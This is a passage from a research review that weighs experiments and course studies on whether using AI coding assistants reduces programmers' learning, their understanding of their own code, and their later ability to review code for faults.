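A learner can also study a worked example, an expert's complete solution to a problem. In the review *Parsons Problems and Beyond*, Ericson and colleagues (2022) describe the well-known finding that people often learn more from worked examples than from solving the problems themselves. Researchers have studied the method in mathematics, physics and programming. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner writing a loop from scratch may be too occupied with where the colon goes to learn much about how loops work.

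If beginners can learn more from reading someone else's solution than from producing one, the claim that people learn "only by writing" looks wrong for them. But students learn best when worked examples alternate with similar problems to solve, so the examples can replace only some of the practice. Students also have to make an effort to understand the examples, and they don't always do so. An AI assistant's answer resembles a worked example, but it usually arrives when the learner is trying to finish a task, which may be a poor moment to study it.

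The benefit of reading solutions also shrinks as people gain expertise, and can reverse, with more advanced learners doing better by solving problems. This is probably the best support in this research for the claim about reviewers. Reading solutions might prepare a future reviewer very well in the first month but poorly in the third year, when they need to get beyond the basics. However, the reversal favours solving problems in general, which includes hard debugging exercises.

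Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed teaching students to read code before they write it. Fowler and colleagues describe a sequence in which students receive instruction, practice and feedback on each skill in turn. The approach teaches reading directly rather than as a by-product of writing, but writing remains part of the course. Fowler and colleagues suggest using the same format to compare orders, with some students tracing code before they explain it and others doing the reverse. Because four skills can be taught in 24 orders, they suggest randomly assigning students to orders on an online platform large enough to test them all.

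### From beginners to reviewers

This evidence weighs against the claim that beginners learn only by writing code. Tracing practice may help them write, worked examples can teach them more than solving problems does, and in the 2017 comparison students who solved Parsons problems learned about as much as those who wrote code, in less time. The claim that beginners learn mainly by writing is harder to judge, because most of these methods supplemented courses in which students also wrote code. A direct test would have one group write programs while another spent the same hours tracing, explaining and repairing them, and then have both groups look for faults in code they had never seen.

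Most of the exam questions didn't ask students to look for faults. A student could explain the purpose of the bank's `withdraw` function and get full marks without noticing the race condition. The 2008 exam included some questions closer to review. Students averaged 66% on finding syntax errors, which a computer would report anyway, and 25% on a question that asked them to explain why code that ran sometimes crashed. After a semester of programming that included writing code, most of them still couldn't do the part of review for which a company would need a person.

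Experienced people read code differently from students. Lopez and colleagues report that when researchers asked academics to explain a piece of code, the academics almost always summarised its purpose, whereas many students described it line by line. But the academics had presumably spent years both reading and writing programs, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of practice caused the difference. We also can't tell whether people who quickly see a program's purpose find more of its faults.

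None of this research shows how people develop deep expertise over years. Students took the exams during or at the end of a first course, and the 2017 experiment followed students for a week. A Parsons problem typically takes less than ten minutes, whereas the 2022 review attributes what experts notice to thousands of hours of practice. Studies of beginners cannot establish how many of those hours a future reviewer must spend writing code.

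## Laboratory experiments on learning and understanding with AI

Researchers have also tested directly how letting AI write code affects what people know. Participants complete a programming task with or without an AI assistant, then take a knowledge test without the assistant.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a new tool, as programmers often have to do at work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools and would presumably have preferred a different result, so bias in its favour is unlikely to explain their findings.

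The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code that other programs can use) for asynchronous programming. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had access to their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The other half had no AI. Everyone could search the web and had instructions with examples.

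Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and in the other they fetched records and dealt with missing ones. They knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as possible. The quiz had 14 questions, worth a total of 27 points, on concepts, reading code and debugging. It had no code-writing questions because people can easily look up syntax.

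The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the points available, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The effect size was d = 0.738. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the AI group. The p-value was 0.010, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 100 such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With 26 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true d anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

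The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a clear time saving and a much larger learning loss (d = 1.7), though experiments that small can exaggerate effects. People without AI in the pilot had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study.

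Two other pilots failed because some people in the group without AI used it anyway: 35% in one pilot, and about 25% in the next despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Such cheating would normally make the two groups look more alike, so experiments that don't monitor participants may underestimate the effect of AI.

More than half of the study's participants reported at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less, although Anthropic's summary calls them "mostly junior". Someone can have coded for seven years and still hold a junior job. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the experiment is good evidence that experienced programmers learn less about something new when they use AI. Four people are too few to show much about novices.

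### Debugging, reading and review

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but their explanation is plausible. Both groups read code during the tasks, but people without AI ran into more errors, with a median of three against one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from calling an asynchronous function without `await`, in which case the function never runs and Python prints a warning. Someone working without AI then has to find out what `await` does.

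Reviewers mostly read code, but they read it to find errors, and in that respect review is closer to debugging. The small gap in reading therefore offers limited reassurance. If the debugging result holds up, people who learn a library through AI will be weakest at finding errors, the most important part of review.

Debugging also differs from review because it usually starts from a symptom, such as a crash or a warning, whereas a reviewer often has no sign that anything is wrong. Python warns about a forgotten `await`, but the race condition in the bank's `withdraw` function produces no message. The people who worked without AI got extra practice mostly with faults that the computer pointed out. The quiz results don't show whether that practice would help them find faults that produce no message.

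### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
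| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The researchers assigned only the assistant at random, and participants chose how to use it, so this result doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it the right questions. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could get by asking only about concepts, while someone who was lost might have kept asking the assistant for repairs, and might have scored badly without AI too. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Anthropic's summary makes no causal claim about the patterns, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper on AI and skill, likewise treats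 the average effect as causal and the differences between patterns as descriptive.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise notes that, in trials generally, researchers can randomise which tool people get but not how they think while using it. They can, however, randomise tools that encourage different habits. The experiment in *AI Cosmos* (2026) did this by randomly giving 54 learners one of three assistants. One was an ordinary chatbot. The other two would not give complete solutions, and one of these, AI Cosmos, also had a workbench where learners wrote, ran and debugged code. Learners with AI Cosmos improved most, whether their starting scores were high or low. This supports the idea that people learn something by working through errors. But each group had fewer than 20 people, the researchers were testing their own system, and nobody worked without AI.

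Shen and Tamkin also compared nine people who pasted the assistant's code into their file with nine who typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. If people learn by writing code, it is presumably because they have to work out what to write and deal with what goes wrong.

### Understanding one's own code

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning even more than their chat assistant had, because agents require less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent, but they measured how well people understood the code they had just produced, which they distinguish from learning a skill that can be applied to other programs.

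An engineer may know asynchronous programming thoroughly and still not know how the module an agent wrote last week works. That engineer can fix this by spending an afternoon reading the module, but the same reading may not help much if the engineer doesn't know asynchronous programming. Understanding one's own code is closer to what Naur called the theory of a program, and losing it adds to comprehension debt. The claim that AI will leave companies without competent reviewers is mainly about skill.

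Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each edit. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The students had 50 minutes and weren't told in the instructions that they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

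Agent users produced more accurate games in less time. They then did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.80. The difference varied a lot between types of question:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
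| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The gap between agent users and chatbot users was widest when students had to recognise their own code. Agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They may have had more to remember, since their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. Reviewers also have little need to remember code, because they have it on the screen.

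The last two rows are more relevant to review because those questions showed students the code. Agent users were clearly worse at saying what a part was for, but just as good at predicting the effect of a change. One prediction question asked what would happen if the label on the game's status line changed in one file but not in the file that updates it. (The status would never update.) Reviewers constantly make predictions like this. Both groups got about a quarter of the prediction questions wrong, which left plenty of room for a difference to appear, though Balepur and colleagues suggest the questions may have been too easy. They also suggest that agent users may still have understood how the website behaved. So the experiment is strong evidence that people remember less of the code an agent writes for them, and weaker evidence that they would review it badly.

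The students who reviewed the agent's work most carefully also understood it best. The seven who approved changes file by file at least some of the time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let edits through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, so the difference may not come from the reviewing. Even they scored below the average chatbot user, which suggests that close review replaces only part of what people get from writing the code.

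### Extending the code without the agent

Balepur and colleagues then gave everyone the restricted chatbot and 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button. Those who had earlier used the agent did slightly better than those who had used the chatbot, though the difference could easily be chance. We would expect the agent users to have done worse if they had understood their code less well.

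The researchers attribute this to two opposite effects of using agents. Agent users started with better code, and it's easier to add a reset button to a game that already works. But they understood that code less well, which held them back. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the result reversed, and agent users did worse.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because the tool itself affected accuracy on the first task. Nearly any student could get an accurate game from the agent, whereas a chatbot user with an equally accurate game was probably a strong programmer. Comparing students with equally accurate games may therefore mean comparing stronger programmers with a more mixed group. Balepur and colleagues reduced this problem by also adjusting for students' earlier scores on a background quiz, but twelve multiple-choice questions can't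 capture every relevant difference. The original comparison doesn't need such adjustments, and in it, agent users were about as able to extend their code as the others.

### Prior skill and the second step of the claim

That background quiz tested knowledge of the three web languages in the task. Among chatbot users, students with higher quiz scores built more accurate games. Among agent users, there was no clear difference in accuracy between the games of novices and those of stronger programmers. But in both groups, students who knew more beforehand understood their code better afterwards.

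Programming skill still predicted comprehension, though it no longer predicted accuracy. This supports the second step of the claim, that competent review needs programming skill, because if agents had made that skill unnecessary, it should have stopped predicting both. Two students could hand in equally good games while one was much better placed to explain the code. A company that judged new employees by their finished work would therefore have trouble telling which of them could review an agent's changes.

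The support is indirect because Balepur and colleagues measured comprehension, not the ability to find faults. Students with higher quiz scores may also have been more able or motivated. The result provides no evidence on the third step, because the quiz measured what students knew, not whether they had learned it by writing code, reading it or taking a course.

The experiment offers some reassurance about Spinellis's concern that people would overestimate their understanding of AI-written code. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups students' ratings were a reasonable guide to their scores. But they still preferred the agent, despite knowing that they understood less.

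### Testing again two days later

A gap that appears minutes after a task might disappear or grow by the end of the week. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested students twice. The students, who were at or near the end of a first programming course, had 30 minutes to complete three short tasks in C. One group used ChatGPT, and the other used Google with its AI features turned off. The analysis covered 55 students.

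The ChatGPT group earned 89% on the tasks and the other group 69%. Both groups then answered ten open questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and some about details of their own solutions. The quiz therefore mixed skill with understanding of one's own code. Students answered the same questions again 48 hours later:

| | ChatGPT | Google without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
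| Score 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The effect sizes were 0.71 immediately and 0.77 two days later, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. The ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with, so this is evidence that they failed to form skills, not that they lost them. The later result is harder to interpret because the questions were repeated. Answering them the first time was practice, which may have helped both groups remember material they would otherwise have forgotten.

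The students who used ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24. They may have remembered less simply because they saw less of the material. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, since using ChatGPT was one reason they spent less time. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, both groups took about equally long and the AI group still learned less, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

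Their observations also complicate the advice to use AI only as a tutor. One student asked ChatGPT for hints and questions instead of answers. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task and never started the third. It may be hard to both learn from an AI and finish the work in about half an hour.

### Experiments that found no clear difference

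Other experiments have not found a loss of understanding. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2. On questions about the application, they scored 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

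This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm. With only 15 people, the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. That familiarity should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss. Fatigue could have lowered their scores, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The experiment in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026) avoided order effects by giving ChatGPT to only one of two groups. Participants had to change a 35,000-line program. According to Qiao and colleagues, both groups understood the program about equally well.

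In both of these experiments, people worked on a large program that somebody else had written, and the questions in Qiao and colleagues' study were mostly about that program. Even participants who worked without AI had written little of it, so they had less of an advantage in answering. In the experiments that found a loss, people answered questions about a library they had just used for the first time or code they had just produced. Someone who does that work without AI has to think about nearly everything the test covers. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in their tools, participants and time limits, so this is a guess.

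Qiao and colleagues did find large differences in habits between people using Copilot. Those who understood the application better went back 4.7 times as often as the others to inspect code after writing it. They also spent about twice as large a share of their time writing code and about a third as large a share reading Copilot's responses. As with Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, people chose these habits themselves, and stronger programmers may be more inclined to check their work.

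An older experiment doesn't clearly show the loss. In 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 69 beginners 45 Python tasks, and 33 of the beginners had help from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. As Bergh and Vassar describe it, AI improved the beginners' work but had no significant effect on what they retained, immediately or a week later. (Balepur and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence of harm, which doesn't fit that description.) The beginners did many more tasks than the people in the later experiments, so they may have had more chances to catch up. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect.

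In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates watch a ten-minute video about a programming technique and then try to apply it to a problem, using either GPT-3.5 or ordinary websites. GPT-3.5 helped the students solve the problem, especially the beginners, but didn't consistently help them understand the technique. Each combination of experience level and tool had only six students, and the researchers judged understanding from two short written answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about the size of any effect.

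### What an hour of work can show

These experiments make it likely that people who use AI on a new programming task learn less from that session than people who don't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a similar result in mathematics. In a trial with about a thousand school students, a basic GPT-4 tutor raised performance on practice problems by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%.

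It is much less clear how the loss would develop over a career. A programmer who finishes a first Trio task without understanding it may well learn the library the following week, when something breaks, but one who treats every new library this way might fall further behind each year. Nobody in these experiments had to use the material again at work. Shen and Tamkin's participants received a flat fee and had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job depended on it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, includes two larger coding experiments, with 275 and 176 participants, but lists only an unaided test after the task for each. The longest follow-up among the coding experiments described here was a week.

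Another limit is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far behind the models companies now use, and none of these experiments tested a current agent working on a large program for hours. The older models could already write complete solutions to the experiments' small tasks, so a better model might not have changed the results much, but the difference could be larger at work. Newer agents leave people with fewer errors to fix, so people may learn less, but these agents may also explain code better to anyone who asks.

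The tests also barred all participants from using AI, whereas a reviewer at a company can ask an AI system what a function does. A fair test of reviewers would allow this, but it would also have to check whether they notice when the explanation is wrong, because a reviewer who doesn't notice adds nothing to the AI's own review.

None of the tests asked people to review a proposed change. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) comes closer, with a design in which the experimenter inserts faults into code and participants mark them without outside help. Participants check code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a language model, and code they have never seen. If they find more faults in code they wrote than in unfamiliar code, the difference measures how much writing it helped. If they do no better on code they produced with a model than on unfamiliar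 code, producing it did not help them find its faults. This design still measures only how well people know a particular program. To find out whether years of AI use make programmers worse reviewers, researchers would have to follow some programmers who use AI and some who don't for months or years, then give them all the same unfamiliar code to check.

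## Studies of programming courses that allow AI

In several laboratory experiments, people who used AI on a new programming task learned less from that session. Studies of whole courses can help show whether students make up this loss over a semester or fall further behind.

### The average over ten studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 participants. Each study compared the exam scores of people who had learned programming with AI and people who had learned without it. The AI groups did slightly better on average (g = 0.14), but the 95% interval runs from -0.18 to 0.47, so the true average effect could be a small loss or a moderate gain. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

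Much of that variation depended on whether the AI group could still use AI in the exam:

| Exam | Studies | Average effect of AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group could use AI | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Nobody could use AI | 7 | -0.06 | -0.36 to 0.24 |

The 0.76 is poor evidence of learning, because students who use AI in the exam can hand in answers they could not have worked out themselves. Maier and colleagues also judged all three of those studies to have a high or critical risk of bias. The seven studies with unaided exams are more informative, and their average is close to zero.

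This is more encouraging than the laboratory results. The loss Shen and Tamkin measured (d = 0.74) is about twice the largest average loss inside the interval. But even with an average near zero, AI could do real harm in some courses and real good in others. The exam rule explained about 45% of the variation between studies. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, after accounting for that rule, the true effect varies across settings with a standard deviation of about 0.37. If those effects follow a bell curve around -0.06, there would be a loss of 0.3 or more in about a quarter of settings and a gain that large in about a sixth.

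The average could also be near zero because the groups used AI to a similar extent. Some of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants used AI against instructions, and teachers can hardly prevent that over a semester. Some students who have access may seldom use it. Either behavior would make the measured loss or gain smaller than the real one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies did not control who actually used AI.

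Few of the ten studies lasted a semester. Of the seven with unaided exams, only two ran for more than ten weeks. Another two were laboratory experiments, including Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment with Codex. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies, but with so few studies, only a very large difference would have been significant.

### Having students explain their code

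*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a first programming course at Utah State University that let its 96 students use AI freely on their assignments and checked each week whether they understood what they handed in. After each assignment, a teaching assistant interviewed each student for 15 minutes, asking them to describe their solution in plain English, match their plan to parts of the code and run some tests. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade, and a student who missed it got zero for the whole assignment.

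Fowles and colleagues compared the students' exam scores with those of the two previous years, when the same instructor had set identical exams but banned AI. Scores on the first exam were about 2% higher than in either earlier year. On the second exam they were almost the same as in 2023 and about 2% higher than in 2024. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judging from the published test statistics, a true drop of more than about 3% is unlikely.

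The study doesn't isolate the effect of the interviews, though. To free up time for them, the instructor cancelled one class a week and moved the lectures to videos, leaving the remaining classes for exercises. Courses arranged this way tend to produce slightly more learning, which could have hidden a small loss from AI. The earlier students had probably used AI too, despite the ban, so the study probably compares some AI use with somewhat more. In records of students' typing, pasted text made up 61% of the characters entered in 2024, compared with 68% once the course allowed AI. Those figures overstate AI use because they count every insertion of more than two characters, including suggestions from the code editor.

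The students spent about as long on their assignments as the previous year's students had. Fowles and colleagues suspect that the prospect of an interview kept them working, and 90% of those surveyed said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better. The main complaint was that some assistants were harsher than others, and one interview lasted an hour and twenty minutes.

In these interviews, which the course called code reviews, students took the author's role and explained code they had already had time to study. A reviewer at a company has to think of the questions, so the teaching assistants, who asked questions about other people's programs every week, may have had more useful practice than the students.

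Interviews also take a lot of staff time, with 96 interviews of 15 minutes each adding up to 24 hours a week. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on a course that used an AI examiner instead. The examiner's scores for a 16-minute dialogue about each student's own code were unrelated to the quality of that code, but correlated with the student's performance across the whole degree. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that agent users with equally good programs could differ a lot in how well they understood them. The comparison with human examiners is still to come, and a better measure of understanding doesn't by itself show that students gained any.

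### A first course with less writing

The University of California, San Diego, went further and changed what its first programming course teaches. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the course, in which students used GitHub Copilot in their code editor from the first week. The course put less emphasis on writing code from scratch and more on reading code, testing it and breaking large problems into smaller ones. The study comes closer than most to testing whether people can learn to read code with less practice in writing it.

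The final exam included seven questions that researchers had given to students in several countries before AI tools were common. Six asked students to trace code or predict its result, and the seventh asked them to explain the purpose of a loop in their own words. The San Diego students scored about the same as the earlier international averages on most questions, and 11% higher on the explanation question. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that practice writing requests for Copilot and judging its output may have helped.

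The comparison is loose, because no group at the same university took a traditional course at the same time. If San Diego students would normally beat the international average, matching it could mean they learned less than they would have in a traditional course. They also wrote a fair amount of code themselves. The teachers encouraged them to do most homework without Copilot, since most exam questions didn't allow it. So the result weakens the claim that beginners need as much practice writing code as they used to get, but it can't show that they would do well with none.

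The seven questions did not test whether students could write code, and many students doubted their own ability to do so. In surveys halfway through the course and at the end, about a quarter of respondents worried that they relied on Copilot too much. One wrote, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot." Others had decided to turn Copilot off or to try each problem without it first.

### Tutors that withhold solutions

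A teacher can also offer an AI tutor that gives hints but refuses to write the answer. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes one that based its hints on the course materials. Students used it for four weeks and found it helpful, though some kept trying to get complete solutions from it. The researchers did not measure learning.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* summarises an experiment by Bassner and colleagues (2026), who gave 452 introductory programming students in Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. Some students had an AI tutor called Iris that withheld solutions, some had ordinary ChatGPT and some had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI. On an unaided test, the Iris group's gain was 0.07 standard deviations below that of the group without AI, and the ChatGPT group's was 0.01 below. If the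 groups were about equal in size, the experiment would probably have detected a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. It is unclear why the results differ. Perhaps even the students without AI learned little from the exercise, so using AI could not have reduced learning by much.

In the school mathematics trial where practice with GPT-4 lowered later exam scores, a second group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a tutor. Students with the ordinary version scored 0.19 standard deviations below those without AI, but students with the tutor version scored only 0.01 below. The tutor version seems to have prevented the loss without raising scores.

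Mayr (2026), in *Knowledge Markers*, describes a programming experiment with a sharper contrast. Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked novices to find and fix a race condition, the kind of fault in the bank's `withdraw` function, after suddenly switching off their AI assistant:

| Earlier access to AI | Fixed the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 26 |
| Only after explaining what they intended to do | 16 of 26 |
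| Unrestricted | 6 of 26 |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two groups with AI. The gap suggests that having to explain a plan first can preserve most of the ability to repair a fault. However, the test covered only one fault, and people who had always had unrestricted help may have done worse simply because they weren't used to working without it.

The most encouraging result comes from outside programming. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in courses such as statistics and optimisation. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, then randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Many instructors built coaches that asked students questions, or tutors for exam practice, and most required students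 to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. In the classes that started at once, scores on exams taken without AI rose 0.32 standard deviations more than in the waiting classes when the researchers analysed individual students, and 0.26 more when they analysed whole classes.

Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial probably shows the benefit of adding well-designed AI to a course, not what would happen if students had no AI at all. It was also too small to tell which of the many designs worked.

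### AI-made explanations

AI can help students read code without writing any for them. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) tested short animations that follow a program step by step and illustrate it with an analogy. One explained a loop by showing a search through boxes for a bunny. An AI system generated the animations, and a researcher edited them. Students in first programming courses at Delft University of Technology and the University of Toronto Mississauga were randomly given either the animations or written explanations of the same code.

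At Delft, students who watched the animations did better on exercises immediately afterwards, mainly on loops. In the much larger Toronto course, they did no better overall. Final exam results did not differ significantly between the groups at either university. Both groups received the same content, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting an explanation and can't show whether AI explanations are better than none. The Delft result does illustrate that an immediate gain can disappear by the exam, and some of the laboratory losses might fade in the same way.

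### Students' own habits and their grades

Most students decide for themselves how to use AI. Lepp (2026), in *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, surveyed 210 students in a second programming course at the University of Tartu. They could use AI for homework but not in tests. Lepp sorted them by how often they said they used it to write code, find errors and get explanations:

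| Reported AI use | Students | Difficulty of homework (1 to 5) | Second test (out of 16) | Final exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3.2 | 13.1 | 26.6 |
| Low | 50 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| Moderate | 64 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| High for errors and explanations, low for writing code | 32 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 25.3 |
| High for everything | 37 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 25.4 |

The differences in test and exam scores between these groups were not statistically significant. Across all 210 students, those who used AI more tended to score slightly lower, but the correlations were weak. The strongest was about -0.19.

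Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The heaviest users found the homework harder than students who used no AI did, and rated their own understanding lower. AI may have left them understanding less, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling. In the second case, AI would look harmful even if it was helping them keep up. Lepp suggests that such help may explain why the scores were similar. AI could also look more helpful than it is, because keen students may ask it for more explanations and would have done well anyway.

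Lepp checked the students' grades in the previous course and found no significant differences between the groups, which counts against the idea that the heavy users were weaker from the start. But the previous course taught Python, and a student who managed that could still have trouble with Java and a new style of programming. The survey was given in the eleventh week, and a third of the class didn't answer it, so it may have missed many of the students who were doing worst.

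In Lepp's study, students who used AI mainly for errors and explanations did no better than the rest. This adds to the doubt that such habits explain the good quiz scores of some AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. However, Lepp's result relies on students' memory of their habits, and only 32 students mainly used AI this way.

Other studies of this kind have found little, sometimes because an effect would have been hard to detect. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) reports no linear relationship between students' AI use and their scores, including on written quizzes about their own assignments. One of its published p-values implies that only about 14 students were in that comparison. *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (2026) found nearly identical test scores among AI users and non-users in two open online courses, but both groups averaged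 at least 9.79, apparently out of 10. In one of these courses, non-users completed about twice as many optional exercises. They may have been keener to begin with, or AI users may have felt less need to practise. Mayr reports that Jošt and colleagues (2024) found lower final grades among students who relied more on AI to write and debug code, but weaker students' greater need for help could equally explain this.

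### From the exam to a large program

Exams in first courses mostly test small pieces of code. At Utah State, students answered multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions about Python's syntax, data types and logic, and traced short snippets. A future reviewer needs these basics, but a student could get full marks without ever opening a program that someone else wrote, or one with more than a few files.

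The online shop's download feature fits in three lines, so a teacher could put it in an exam and ask what is wrong with it. Someone reviewing the real change would also have to find out how the rest of the program checks who is logged in and whether it already has an export function. They would have to decide which of perhaps thousands of files to open, without being told that there was a fault to find. None of these course studies tested students on anything like that, so equal exam scores don't show whether students who used AI would review a large program as well as students who didn't.

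The exams may also have protected learning. Students who let AI do their homework knew they would later be tested without it, which gave them a reason to catch up. This may partly explain why the average loss in courses looks smaller than the losses in some laboratory experiments, where people had no time to go back over the material. Engineers rarely face an unaided exam at work, so they may have less reason to learn what an agent did for them. Yet most of them would have to learn to review large programs on the job, if companies still hire beginners.

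## Experiments on finding faults in AI-written code

Researchers can study review more directly by giving people code with known faults and counting the faults they find. Such experiments can test the first two steps of the claim, that AI-written code needs a competent human reviewer and that competent review needs programming skill. The first step would be in doubt if AI reviewers caught nearly every fault by themselves, and the second if people who had never programmed found as many faults as programmers did.

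Researchers need to include correct code and count false alarms, which are rejections of code with nothing wrong in it, as well as the faults found. Otherwise, someone who rejected every change would get a perfect score.

The faults used in an experiment should also resemble the ones AI systems make. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most kinds of bug in AI-written code easy to identify, with syntax errors among the simplest. They had more trouble when the model had misunderstood the request, assumed something without checking it or left out an unusual case, such as the simultaneous withdrawals in the bank's `withdraw` function. An experiment based on syntax errors would therefore overestimate reviewers' ability to find faults.

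### Over-reliance and how to detect it

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when one should have rejected it. In an early experiment, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and gave some of them an AI assistant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. That looks like over-reliance, though the participants were writing code rather than reviewing a finished change, and assistants were much weaker then.

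Later evidence is less uniform. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a plan for a new experiment on repairing security faults with AI, calls the results from human participants mixed but concerning. For example, the agent users studied by Balepur and colleagues knew they understood their code less well, so they were not overconfident in the same way.

To find out whether reviewers defer to AI in particular, researchers can show the same code to different people and change only the label saying who wrote it. Suppose 50 of 100 reviewers accept the faulty `withdraw` when they think a colleague wrote it, and 70 of another 100 accept it when they think an AI did. The code is identical, so the label probably caused most of the difference.

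In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a suggested edit while reviewing a change. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI, and accounted for whether the edit was correct. Participants accepted wrong edits more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

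People accepted wrong edits, but apparently because the code was hard to follow, not because they thought a machine had written it. This gives the second step some support, since code that is hard for one reviewer may be easy for another who knows more. But Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code, not the skill of the reviewers, so the result can't show that better programmers would have rejected more of the wrong edits.

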